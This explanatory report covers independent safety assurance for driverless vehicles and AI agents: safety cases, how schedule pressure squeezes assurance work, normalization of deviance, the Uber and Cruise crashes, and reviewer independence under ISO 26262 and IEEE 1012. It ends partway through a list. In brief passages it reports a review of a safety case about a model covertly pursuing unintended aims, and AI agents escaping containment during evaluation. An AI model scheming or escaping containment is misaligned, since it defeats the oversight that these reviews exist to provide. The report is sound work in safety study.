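# Coordinating engineering development with independent safety assurance before autonomous systems are deployed

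## What independent safety assurance means for an autonomous system

Independent safety assurance means that people other than a system's builders check the claim that it is safe enough. Aviation, nuclear power and defence have practised versions of it for decades. Companies that build driverless vehicles, robots and AI agents now need it for systems that act without a person at the controls.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 meeting in Manchester where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear safety and civil aviation, discussed such systems. It uses a similar definition but specifies that the system acts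 without *full*, direct human control, which allows for degrees of autonomy. A driverless delivery vehicle has a good deal of autonomy, and so does an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan its own steps and acts through tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment system.

The examples from here on use an invented company that plans to put 100 driverless delivery vehicles into one city after 52 weeks. The first 42 weeks are for engineering and the last 10 are for assurance.

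### Hazards, residual risk and operating conditions

A hazard is a way the system could cause harm, and many hazards arise without anything breaking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, distinguishes two kinds of safety in its original text (since amended). Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a camera failing. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise when every part is working, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in fog or a passenger making a foreseeable mistake. For an AI agent, operational safety is probably the larger concern, because an agent can delete the wrong files without any component failing.

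Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is what remains after the company has applied all its safety measures, and it is never zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The European Commission calls a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and the same operating conditions. The draft UN rules of January 2026 require a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These standards differ because manually driven traffic includes tired and drunk drivers, so a vehicle could do better than that traffic and still fall short of a careful driver.

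The most capable AI models have no equivalent of the human driver to be compared with. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) instead gives an illustrative threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. No test programme could directly observe a rate that low, so anyone who claims that the risk is below that threshold must argue from indirect evidence. That argument is a large part of what an assurance team has to check.

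Any such judgement holds only for stated operating conditions, which are the places, tasks, permissions and circumstances for which a system is approved. Vehicle engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and the EU definition covers geography, time of day, weather and road features. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a statement of who may use it, which tools it may use, and what it may do without asking permission.

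AI developers have found this statement hard to write. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined the argument, because confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that developers make about their own product. The reviewers praised its clarity, but they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some of the developer's own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

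### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification asks whether the makers built the system to its specification. Validation asks whether the system is fit for its use. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, wrote the relation down in a compact form that they took from earlier work on software requirements. Let R be what people need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the surroundings, and P the finished program. Sound development then needs two things to be true:

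- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification, in a world where the assumptions hold, delivers what people need.

Verification covers only the first line. Suppose the invented company specifies that a vehicle with a failed sensor must pull over to the kerb, and its vehicles do so in every test. The specification is based on the assumption that the kerb is free. On a street with a cycle lane along the kerb, a vehicle that follows the specification perfectly will pull into the path of cyclists. More testing against the same specification will never reveal this, because the error is in S and W. Sion and April leave such errors to human approval of the requirements and to evidence from actual operation.

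The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for evidence both that the system meets its safety requirements and that those requirements are valid for the system as designed and built.

Assurance means producing justified confidence in such claims. Its central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds; the objectives, which define "safe enough"; the evidence; and the arguments that connect the evidence to the objectives. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because they lack an argument for why they should be enough.

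Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguments about autonomous systems with learned components, add the idea of a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim. The invented company might claim that its vehicles detect pedestrians in all permitted weather and cite thousands of hours of trials. If all the trials took place in summer, that is a defeater, and the company must either answer it with new evidence or narrow the claim.

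Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not push companies to think comprehensively about safety. The evidence that they work is thin. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical support for their effectiveness, although practitioners mostly believe in them, and critics have warned that a poor safety case gives false comfort because good ones are so hard to write and to review. (The details of reviewing one belong with the release decision.)

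A safety case concerns one system, while a safety management system is a company's standing procedures for finding, reducing, monitoring and answering for safety risks. The two depend on each other. The Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to include evidence that the company ran its safety management system as defined and that the people in key roles were competent.

Most of this vocabulary comes from physical machinery, but it also applies easily to software agents. The table compares the delivery vehicle with an AI agent that repairs faults in a company's software and has access to the company's live servers.

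| Term | Driverless delivery vehicle | AI agent that repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Turning across a cyclist it has not detected | Deleting live customer data while clearing old files |
| Operating conditions | Streets, speeds, hours and weather | Code, tools, permissions and spending limits |
| Verification | Does it stop within the specified distance? | Does it stay within its specified permissions? |
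| Validation | Is that distance short enough for a street with a school? | Are those permissions narrow enough for a live service? |
| Residual risk | A child runs out too late for any braking to help | A permitted command has an effect that no test covered |

### Who makes the system safe and who checks

The engineering team designs, builds, trains and tests the system, and is responsible for the schedule. It makes the system safer through measures such as better sensors, lower speeds and tighter permissions. The assurance team separately checks whether the claim that the system is safe enough is justified. An assessor is a person or body who gives a formal judgement on safety evidence they did not produce, and may belong to the assurance team or come from outside the company. The judgement is valuable because the assessor is competent to reach a sound verdict and independent, meaning they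 have no substantial incentive to reach a particular one. There are degrees of independence, and riskier systems generally require more of it.

The regulator, a public authority, may require both the engineering work and the check on it. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer must document that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk, and an approval authority or its technical service then assesses the evidence. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and to monitor and report its performance on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which the US road safety agency issued in January while the rules were still a draft, also lists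 the submission of a valid safety case. A regulator that reads a safety case depends on what the company chose to examine, so the company still needs an assurance team.

Although engineers know the system best and already test it heavily, their word alone is not enough. Incentives are the familiar reason, but self-checking can fail even when nobody has anything to gain. Sion and April describe three ways this happens. A builder may work towards passing the visible tests and lose sight of their purpose. It may misread the specification and base both the product and its tests on that misreading, so the product passes despite the error. Or it may understand everything correctly but test only what it thought of.

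Their experiment isolated the last of these. An AI coding agent wrote three small Python services, five times each, along with its own tests. Other tests, which the agent never saw, confirmed that all 15 programs were correct. The researchers then planted 46 faults, one at a time, in reference versions of the services and counted how many the agent's tests detected. On average, the tests detected 85.1%. A second copy of the same AI model, which worked from the specification first and saw the program only afterwards, wrote tests that detected 95.4%.

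One example shows how the difference arose. The document and payment service used keys to stop a retried payment from going through twice, and these keys had to be tied to the user rather than to a single login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it without failing any of the builder's tests. No bonus or launch date depended on the result. The gap in testing came only from what the builder paid attention to, and a separate reader with the same abilities closed part of it.

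The result deserves some caution because most of the faults were equally visible to both, one of the three services showed no difference, and three small programs cannot show how well an assurance team would do with a vehicle. A checker from a different AI provider detected no more than the builder's own tests, though with only one such pair the cause could be a weaker model. Checkers also make mistakes. Taken at face value, the independent tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs from release, mainly because the researchers' test software could not run some of the tests. After repair, they would still have blocked 8. An assurance team can therefore delay a sound product, so a person has to weigh its objections before acting on them.

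Giving the checker the builder's job also works poorly. Sion and April have their checker demonstrate defects but never fix them, because a checker that repairs the product becomes a second builder with a stake in the outcome.

### What autonomy changes

In a conventional delivery van, the driver is a safety measure. Drivers notice the unexpected, compensate for a worn brake and stop when something feels wrong, and the van's makers can rely on them to do so. Without a driver, the system must do all of this itself, and there must be evidence that it can. At the Manchester workshop, the group on railway inspection robots gave trespassers on the line as an example of something human-operated systems often handle better.

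A remote operator can only partly replace a driver. The EU rules let the operator ask a vehicle to stop but forbid them to drive it, so the vehicle must be able to stop safely on its own. When a system does hand control back to a human, the handover is itself a hazard. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that coordination between system and operator can introduce new failures.

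Much of an autonomous system's behaviour also comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Nobody can check a learned pedestrian detector line by line against a specification, so the safety argument has to rely on the quality of the training data, the training process and trials. A common response is to put a simpler safeguard around the learned part. One of the robots discussed in Manchester, built to inspect rooms with radioactive material, has a separate safety system that monitors for violations and takes corrective action, and its developers verify that system with mathematical proof. Such a safeguard reduces the assurance team's work, but somebody must still show that it monitors for the right things.

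Safety arguments are harder to make for systems that work in open surroundings. A factory robot works in a cage that its makers can describe, but Topcu and colleagues point out that autonomous systems work in places without clear boundaries, which may change abruptly and may contain adversaries. A city street is like this, and so is the internet for an AI agent that reads web pages written by strangers. The main defence is to specify the conditions in which the system may operate, so that the company has a limited range of situations to study. This helps only if the system can detect when it has left those conditions, and the safety argument needs evidence that it can.

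Autonomous systems can also change quickly. A driverless vehicle or an AI agent may receive new software every few weeks, whereas a bridge inspector can return to the same bridge. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance cannot be given just once, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat adaptation over time as a separate part of the assurance argument. The EU rules provide for an identification number for software relevant to an approval. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the case lapses once further training or better tools take the model beyond a stated margin.

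AI models pose an extra difficulty because a safety argument that relies on a model lacking certain abilities stops holding once the model gains them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the argument it reviewed relied on the model lacking abilities such as awareness of its own situation, while developers were working to add many of the same abilities to make the product more useful.

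The ten weeks of assurance at the end of the invented company's plan can therefore cover only the software that exists during those weeks. The assurance team also starts late, in week 43, when the vehicles are already built. The Ministry of Defence has safety cases begin at the concept stage, when their findings can still change the design.

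## How deployment pressure crowds out safety work

An assurance team that starts in week 43 arrives after the design is settled. Its ten weeks are also the only ones the company can still cut if the project runs late.

### The schedule squeeze

Suppose that engineering at the delivery company takes 49 weeks instead of 42. A supplier ships the sensors late, and the software then needs longer than anyone expected to recognise cyclists at night. The company has promised its investors 100 vehicles on the road after week 52 and holds to that date, so assurance gets whatever remains:

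52 weeks to launch − 49 weeks of engineering = 3 weeks of assurance

Engineering overran by a sixth, which cut the time for assurance by 70%. The engineers chose to finish the cyclist detector properly, and the managers chose to keep a promise. Both decisions look responsible on their own, and nobody at the company decided to cut safety work. Assurance lost so much time because it was a short task at the end of a fixed schedule, so every delay in the long task before it reduced the time left. A ten-week delay would have left no time for assurance at all.

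Those three weeks are also less useful than three of the original ten. The team had planned to spend four weeks examining the safety case and the hazard log (the maintained list of ways the system could cause harm) and four running its own trials in rain and after dark, leaving two for engineers to fix whatever the trials uncovered. With only three weeks, the team will probably skip its own trials and read the engineering team's results. It then loses the advantage that Sion and April measured, when a separate tester caught faults that the builder's tests missed. The shorter schedule also leaves no time for repairs. Everyone who might report a serious fault in week 51 knows that the company would then have to launch late or launch with a known fault.

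A delay in building a part is a reason to check that part more thoroughly. For example, a cyclist detector that took seven extra weeks to build is probably the part most likely to still have faults.

The launch date stays fixed because investors will pay their next instalment when the vehicles launch, managers will collect their bonuses, and a rival plans to enter the same city that autumn. The people deciding whether to postpone would certainly suffer losses from a delay within weeks, while a cursory safety check might harm no one, and any harm would probably fall on a member of the public.

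There is also a respectable argument for speed. If driverless vehicles crash less than human drivers do, every month of delay means more deaths. General Motors, the majority owner of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, made a version of this argument in its annual report for 2022, quoted in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. General Motors gave the potential to save lives as one reason to deliver the service as soon as possible, but also said that safety would decide the pace. The argument holds only if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, which the assurance team has not finished checking.

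As the deployment date approaches, the burden of proof tends to shift from the engineers to the assurance team. In week 42 the engineers had to show that the vehicles were safe enough, but by week 50 managers are asking the assurance team to show that they are dangerous, and the team has had little time to find out. Suppose that one serious fault remains and that each week of assurance has a 20% chance of exposing it. The chance of finding the fault is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, over ten weeks, but only 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, over three. The shorter period therefore makes the team less likely to find the evidence it would need to argue for more time. A clean result after three weeks is also weak evidence of safety, though in a launch meeting it looks much like a clean result after ten.

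### Normalization of deviance

A squeeze like this is more worrying if it becomes routine. When the delivery company plans its deployment in a second city, a manager can say that three weeks were enough last time, and the new plan may allow three weeks from the start.

In her study of the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A practice violates a safety norm, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions people redefine the practice as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to AI companies, with *Challenger* as the first of three historical cases.

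On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued against flying. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints would fail. NASA and company managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had documented O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and people at NASA took this as confirmation that the erosion was tolerable. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. By the last night, NASA, which had once required proof that a launch was safe, expected the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe.

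Vaughan found that competent people sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe because their organisation had fed them information that supported the belief. In the rival "amoral calculator" model, managers weigh the drawbacks of breaking a safety rule against the benefits and knowingly choose to break it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A company can discipline a manager who knowingly breaks a rule, but discipline does little about one who followed the procedure and sincerely believed the decision was safe.

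Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from this literature. The first is production pressure, which makes safety procedures feel like obstacles and gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. The delivery company's fixed date is an example of this pressure.

False assurance from prior success is the inference that a system must be safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the delivery company's vehicles complete 300 trips without harming anyone. If the true chance of a harmful event were 1 in 100 per trip, 300 trips without harm would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 100 vehicles each making 20 trips a day, that risk would produce about 20 harmful events every day. The 300 trips do rule out much higher risks, but they are far weaker evidence of safety than they seem to the people who watched them.

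Structural secrecy occurs when a large organisation's division of labour and chain of reporting keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to handling minor anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, so control room practice had moved far from the written procedures. At the delivery company, a depot supervisor might learn to restart a vehicle that brakes for no apparent reason and not think it worth telling the assurance team.

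The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, in which a regulator and the companies it regulates come to rely on mutual trust instead of checks. Barkett and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, which bears on how independent reviewers must be.

These mechanisms can operate even when everyone follows procedure. The delivery company will hold its assurance review in the second city, an assessor will sign it, and the file will be complete. Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that extra rules alone would help. They also expect new industries to be more exposed than old ones, because a company without a mature standard tends to measure itself against competitors under the same pressure.

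Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit in this evidence. They chose their three cases, which are among the most thoroughly investigated organisational failures of the past half-century, for their investigation records. All three ended badly, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Companies that drifted without a disaster, or that noticed the drift and corrected it, rarely face a public inquiry. A review of 33 studies, which the paper cites, found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA, but the review does not provide a failure rate.

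### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Two well-documented cases involving driverless vehicles help test this account. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, examined both the vehicle and the company.

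According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was streaming a television show on her phone.

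Uber's driverless division employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also had the safety manager's duties, so the same person was responsible for keeping the test vehicles running and for judging whether running them was too risky.

Uber had also removed existing protections. Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, each test vehicle carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the collision or reduced its severity. Uber's own system suppressed hard braking for one second after it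 detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and would not brake hard to make a crash less severe if it could no longer prevent it. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had some warning of what happened in Tempe.

The NTSB's listed findings on Uber's fatal self-driving crash do not mention a deadline, a budget or a competitor, so they do not show how much deployment pressure contributed. The agency gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019)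 quotes the agency's chair, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", but the quote does not identify what Uber prioritised instead.

The best evidence of pressure is Uber's explanation for removing the second operator. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road, and that a new tablet had made the recording task easy enough for one person. The first reason means Uber gave up a layer of protection for more testing, which is close to what Barkett and colleagues mean by production pressure. Uber disabled Volvo's braking for a technical reason, since the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. This conflict was solvable, because after the crash Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on how the two systems should share the brakes, and both then ran together. It is unclear from the findings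 whether anyone had wanted to solve it earlier but lacked the time.

Some of the failure looks more like structural secrecy. Uber's trainers taught operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators routinely encountered them on a route the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The software still could not predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block.

Uber later set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams, and the NTSB recommended that it finish building a safety management system. It is uncertain how well such a system resists pressure. The NTSB had faulted Uber's safety culture, and Wichner, Wishart and colleagues point out in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (2024) that most frameworks for these systems have no structure for managing it. Results also differ by industry. Airlines reported 44% fewer accidents in 2015–2023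 than in 2005–2014, after they adopted such systems, while safety events in US public transit rose from 389 to 512 per 100 million miles of service over roughly a decade. Neither comparison separates the system's effect from that of other changes.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise had a safety management system, and its engineering and safety teams raised the right question within a day of its worst accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped briefly, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

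In one of two commissioned reports on what followed, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi probably could not have avoided the first impact. The dragging occurred because the system misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error led the system to reject that position as a stopping place. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

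A report on Cruise's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a meeting of senior managers at 12:40 p.m. the day after the accident. The engineering and safety teams showed that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until its vehicles could better detect a person underneath them or beyond the area very close to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided there was too little data to justify grounding the fleet, given its overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

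Much as at NASA, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to stop. They had to supply data, while the fleet could keep driving without new evidence that it was safe. The appeal to the record is also an example of false assurance. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Those miles are evidence of how often a Cruise vehicle injures a pedestrian, but the two teams were worried about what the vehicle does afterwards. The record provided almost no evidence about that, because the situation had hardly ever arisen. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to operate driverless vehicles.

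Cruise also failed to pass on safety information. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, yet the chief legal officer and the vice-president for global government affairs went into briefings without knowing about it. The complete video became available at 2:14 a.m., but no employee received a notification until 6:28. Cruise waited more than a week after the accident to interview the remote operators who had been in contact with the taxi. In most briefings, its staff played or tried to play the video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel did not find that the staff had meant to mislead.

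The firm did find that one kind of pressure distorted what Cruise told regulators and the press. News reports had wrongly blamed the Cruise vehicle for the whole accident at a time when the company wanted to expand in San Francisco, and its leaders became fixated on correcting the story. The firm did not connect this pressure with the decision to keep the fleet running, and it did not list a launch date or budget among the causes. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open with them. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise accepted these conclusions and disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it.

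Quinn Emanuel's report warrants caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. Neither its report nor Exponent's covers the safety processes of Cruise's vehicles and operations, so neither can show whether Cruise had cut safety work before the accident.

### Shortened testing at AI laboratories

Accident investigators could inspect Uber's and Cruise's records because they had the power to do so or were invited to. But the public evidence about deployment pressure at the laboratories that build the most capable AI models comes largely from what the companies publish and what former employees say.

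Barkett and colleagues believe that all four mechanisms are at work in these laboratories at once, under commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China. A safety evaluation might delay a release, and the experts who test a model for dangerous behaviour may record their findings without the authority to change the outcome. The paper also claims that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who argue for caution, but the works it cites for this don't adequately support it. They are mostly theoretical writing about AI races, two of them from 2016 or earlier, rather than records of release decisions.

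Testimony from named former staff carries more weight than claims from unnamed sources because others can question the people who gave it. Barkett and colleagues cite three people who left OpenAI, namely Daniel Kokotajlo; Jan Leike, its former head of alignment; and William Saunders, who gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. According to the paper, several such accounts describe standards eroding over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and a general complaint that products came before safety is not a measurement. The paper makes shortened testing plausible, but it documents no case of it and doesn't report how many weeks any laboratory tested any model.

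Company statements about safety testing are weak evidence because the laboratory that publishes a safety policy also defines the tests, runs them and decides whether the results permit a release. The latest company document that the paper cites is OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke out of their containment during evaluation. This incident is not evidence that anyone shortened a test to meet a deadline.

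Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" to support their comparison of AI laboratories with NASA and Boeing, and that organisations learning under difficult conditions would also see resignations and repeatedly rewrite their safety policies. AI laboratories also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the structure that produces the pressure stays in place, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Drift might also be harder to spot in AI, because engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal operation.

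### Signs an outsider could check

Outsiders can compare what a company planned with what it did, though they cannot observe its sincerity. A regulator, investor or outside auditor could ask for four things. The last column gives invented figures for the delivery company.

| Sign | How to check it | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance weeks cut per week of delay | Divide the assurance weeks lost by the weeks that engineering slipped | 7 ÷ 7 = 1 |
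| Findings waived | Count the safety findings that a manager accepted without a fix | 9 of 12 |
| Tests narrowed | Compare the original test plan with the tests actually run | No trials in rain or after dark |
| Objections without a written answer | Match each dated objection to a dated reply | 2 of 5 unanswered at launch |

The first figure is the easiest to calculate. A value of 0 means that the launch date moved or the company found the time elsewhere, and a value of 1 means that the whole delay came out of the time for assurance. A 1 on a single project could have a good explanation, such as the assurance team having done much of its work early, but a 1 on every project would suggest that the company routinely makes up for delays by cutting assurance time.

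Waivers should be read as well as counted. Some are justified, since checkers also raise false alarms, as they did in Sion and April's experiment. Auditors should check whether the stated reason concerns the hazard or the schedule, and whether the person who signed is also responsible for meeting that schedule. A complete absence of findings is not reassuring, because it could mean that people have stopped recording them.

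A developer can safely cut tests if it also limits operation to the conditions it still tests. If the delivery company had dropped its trials in the dark and launched only in daylight, its evidence would still have covered the conditions it was approved for. Cutting tests is a warning sign when the permitted conditions stay the same.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document every safety objection, reply to it in writing and pass it upwards by a route that avoids the managers under pressure to ship. Whoever replies in writing has to explain why the system is safe enough, whereas in a meeting they could just say that nobody has proved it isn't.

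All four checks need internal records, which AI laboratories seldom have to show anyone. For these laboratories, Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses only public documents. It places every revision of a laboratory's safety policy on one timeline with safety discoveries and competitors' releases. If the laboratory is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitive events and grow more permissive. The paper does not carry out the test. The result could be hard to interpret, because competitors release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release.

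## Deciding how independent the reviewers must be

Counts of waived findings and shortened tests reveal deployment pressure only after it has weakened the safety checks. A company can act earlier by choosing reviewers who lose nothing if the launch is late, but it must then decide how independent of the engineering team they should be. A colleague on the same team can check an analysis in an afternoon but shares the engineers' manager, habits and bonus. An outside firm shares none of these, though it may need months to learn how the system works. Published standards define several levels of independence between these two.

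### An assessor with something to lose

In *Independence and Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes an assessor who must judge whether a driverless taxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works directly for the head of engineering, who will get a huge bonus if the approval comes on time. An assessor who refuses to sign will immediately lose the job to someone more willing, and the head of engineering promises to ruin their reputation across the industry. The assessor may also have a health problem or a family to support.

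Koopman admits that a small fraction of this would probably be enough to corrupt a review. His head of engineering is no worse than most people. Everyone more senior is in a similar position, including the chief executive, whom the board will dismiss if a late deployment delays the next round of funding. When a system is fairly safe but not safe enough, all of them may do better by launching and hoping that the serious accident happens after the payout.

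He concludes that outcomes eventually follow incentives, whatever people intend. He offers no figures on how often assessors give in to pressure, and he accepts that individual cases can turn out well. But the arrangement he describes is realistic. Barkett and colleagues point out that before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's safety engineers reported to the same chain of managers that was under pressure to fly.

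Koopman defines a safety review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent to perform it and have no substantive incentive to report a particular outcome, beyond their duty to exercise sound professional judgement.

Competence belongs in a definition of independence because reviewers who cannot follow an argument cannot disagree with it, so a company that wants approval can get it from honest people who don't understand the system. Koopman gives the example of a review board for a machine-learning system whose members know operations and general safety engineering well but have only a shallow knowledge of machine learning. Even if every member is an expert in their own field, the board cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. He suggests looking up the review boards of driverless-vehicle companies to see which skills are missing.

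The part about incentives covers much more than threats from a manager. A reviewer might be a close friend of the engineer whose work they review. A reviewer whom management leaves alone might still hold a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the company misses its deadline.

### Person, team or department

The car industry uses ISO 26262, an international standard for functional safety, to decide how independent reviewers must be. The part on management, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles. Engineers first rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and a hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management.

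The rating then determines who may check the work. ISO (2018) defines four levels of independence:

| Level | Who may carry out the check | Status of the check |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | A different person from the author | Recommended |
| I1 | A different person from the author | Required |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior | Required |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority | Required |

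Suppose an engineer at the delivery company has analysed how the cyclist detector could fail. At I1, another engineer on the same team may review the analysis. At I2, the reviewer could come from the braking team, which has its own manager. At I3, the reviewer must come from a department that is independent of the engineering department in management, funding and release authority.

The gap between I2 and I3 is larger than it looks. The engineers who built Koopman's taxi probably report to team leaders, while the assessor reports to the head of engineering. Because the assessor and the engineers have different direct superiors, the assessor could formally satisfy I2 even under threat of dismissal.

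For hazards rated D, the standard requires I3 for nine of its eleven kinds of check. These include the reviews of the safety plan, safety concepts, failure analyses and safety case, as well as the audit of the company's safety processes and the final assessment of the product. The other two, the reviews of the test strategy and the validation plan, require only I2.

Two reviews need I3 at every rating, even for hazards below A. One covers the hazard analysis, and the other covers the analysis of whether a product is new or modified and what the changes affect. This makes sense because these analyses determine how much scrutiny everything else receives. If the delivery company's engineers rated a missed cyclist as A instead of D, the reviews of their safety concept and safety case would fall from I3 to I1. The lower rating could save the engineers a lot of trouble, and they might sincerely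 believe it was correct.

These levels have a narrower scope than a driverless vehicle needs, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A company can still use them for operational safety, which the standard leaves out. The 2018 edition is still current, but DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body, lists a replacement for the management part, in preparation since October 2024. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027.

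Koopman calls the ISO levels a start but objects that they are based on assumptions about how traditional car companies run. One assumption is that a company will appoint a competent reviewer. The levels also don't address bad behavior by senior management. An I3 reviewer in a separate department may still answer to the chief executive who needs the launch, and may own stock options.

The objection about competence is a little too strong. ISO requires companies to manage the competence of their staff and to appoint reviewers under those rules, although each company still judges its own appointments. The objection about management is harder to answer, because "independence" in the standard means organisational independence. Koopman is also thinking of companies that do not try to follow ISO 26262 at all. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, most contracts for car electronics explicitly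 require suppliers to comply, but a start-up that writes its own driving software may have no customer that requires compliance.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have a different way of grading reviewers, which asks what kind of freedom they have. It belongs to IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. IEEE (2025) published the current edition, numbered IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025 to replace the one from 2016. Reviewers can be independent in three respects:

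- **Technical:** they did not help to build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem instead of taking over the engineers'.
- **Managerial:** they choose what to examine, how and when, and they report what they find without the engineers' permission.
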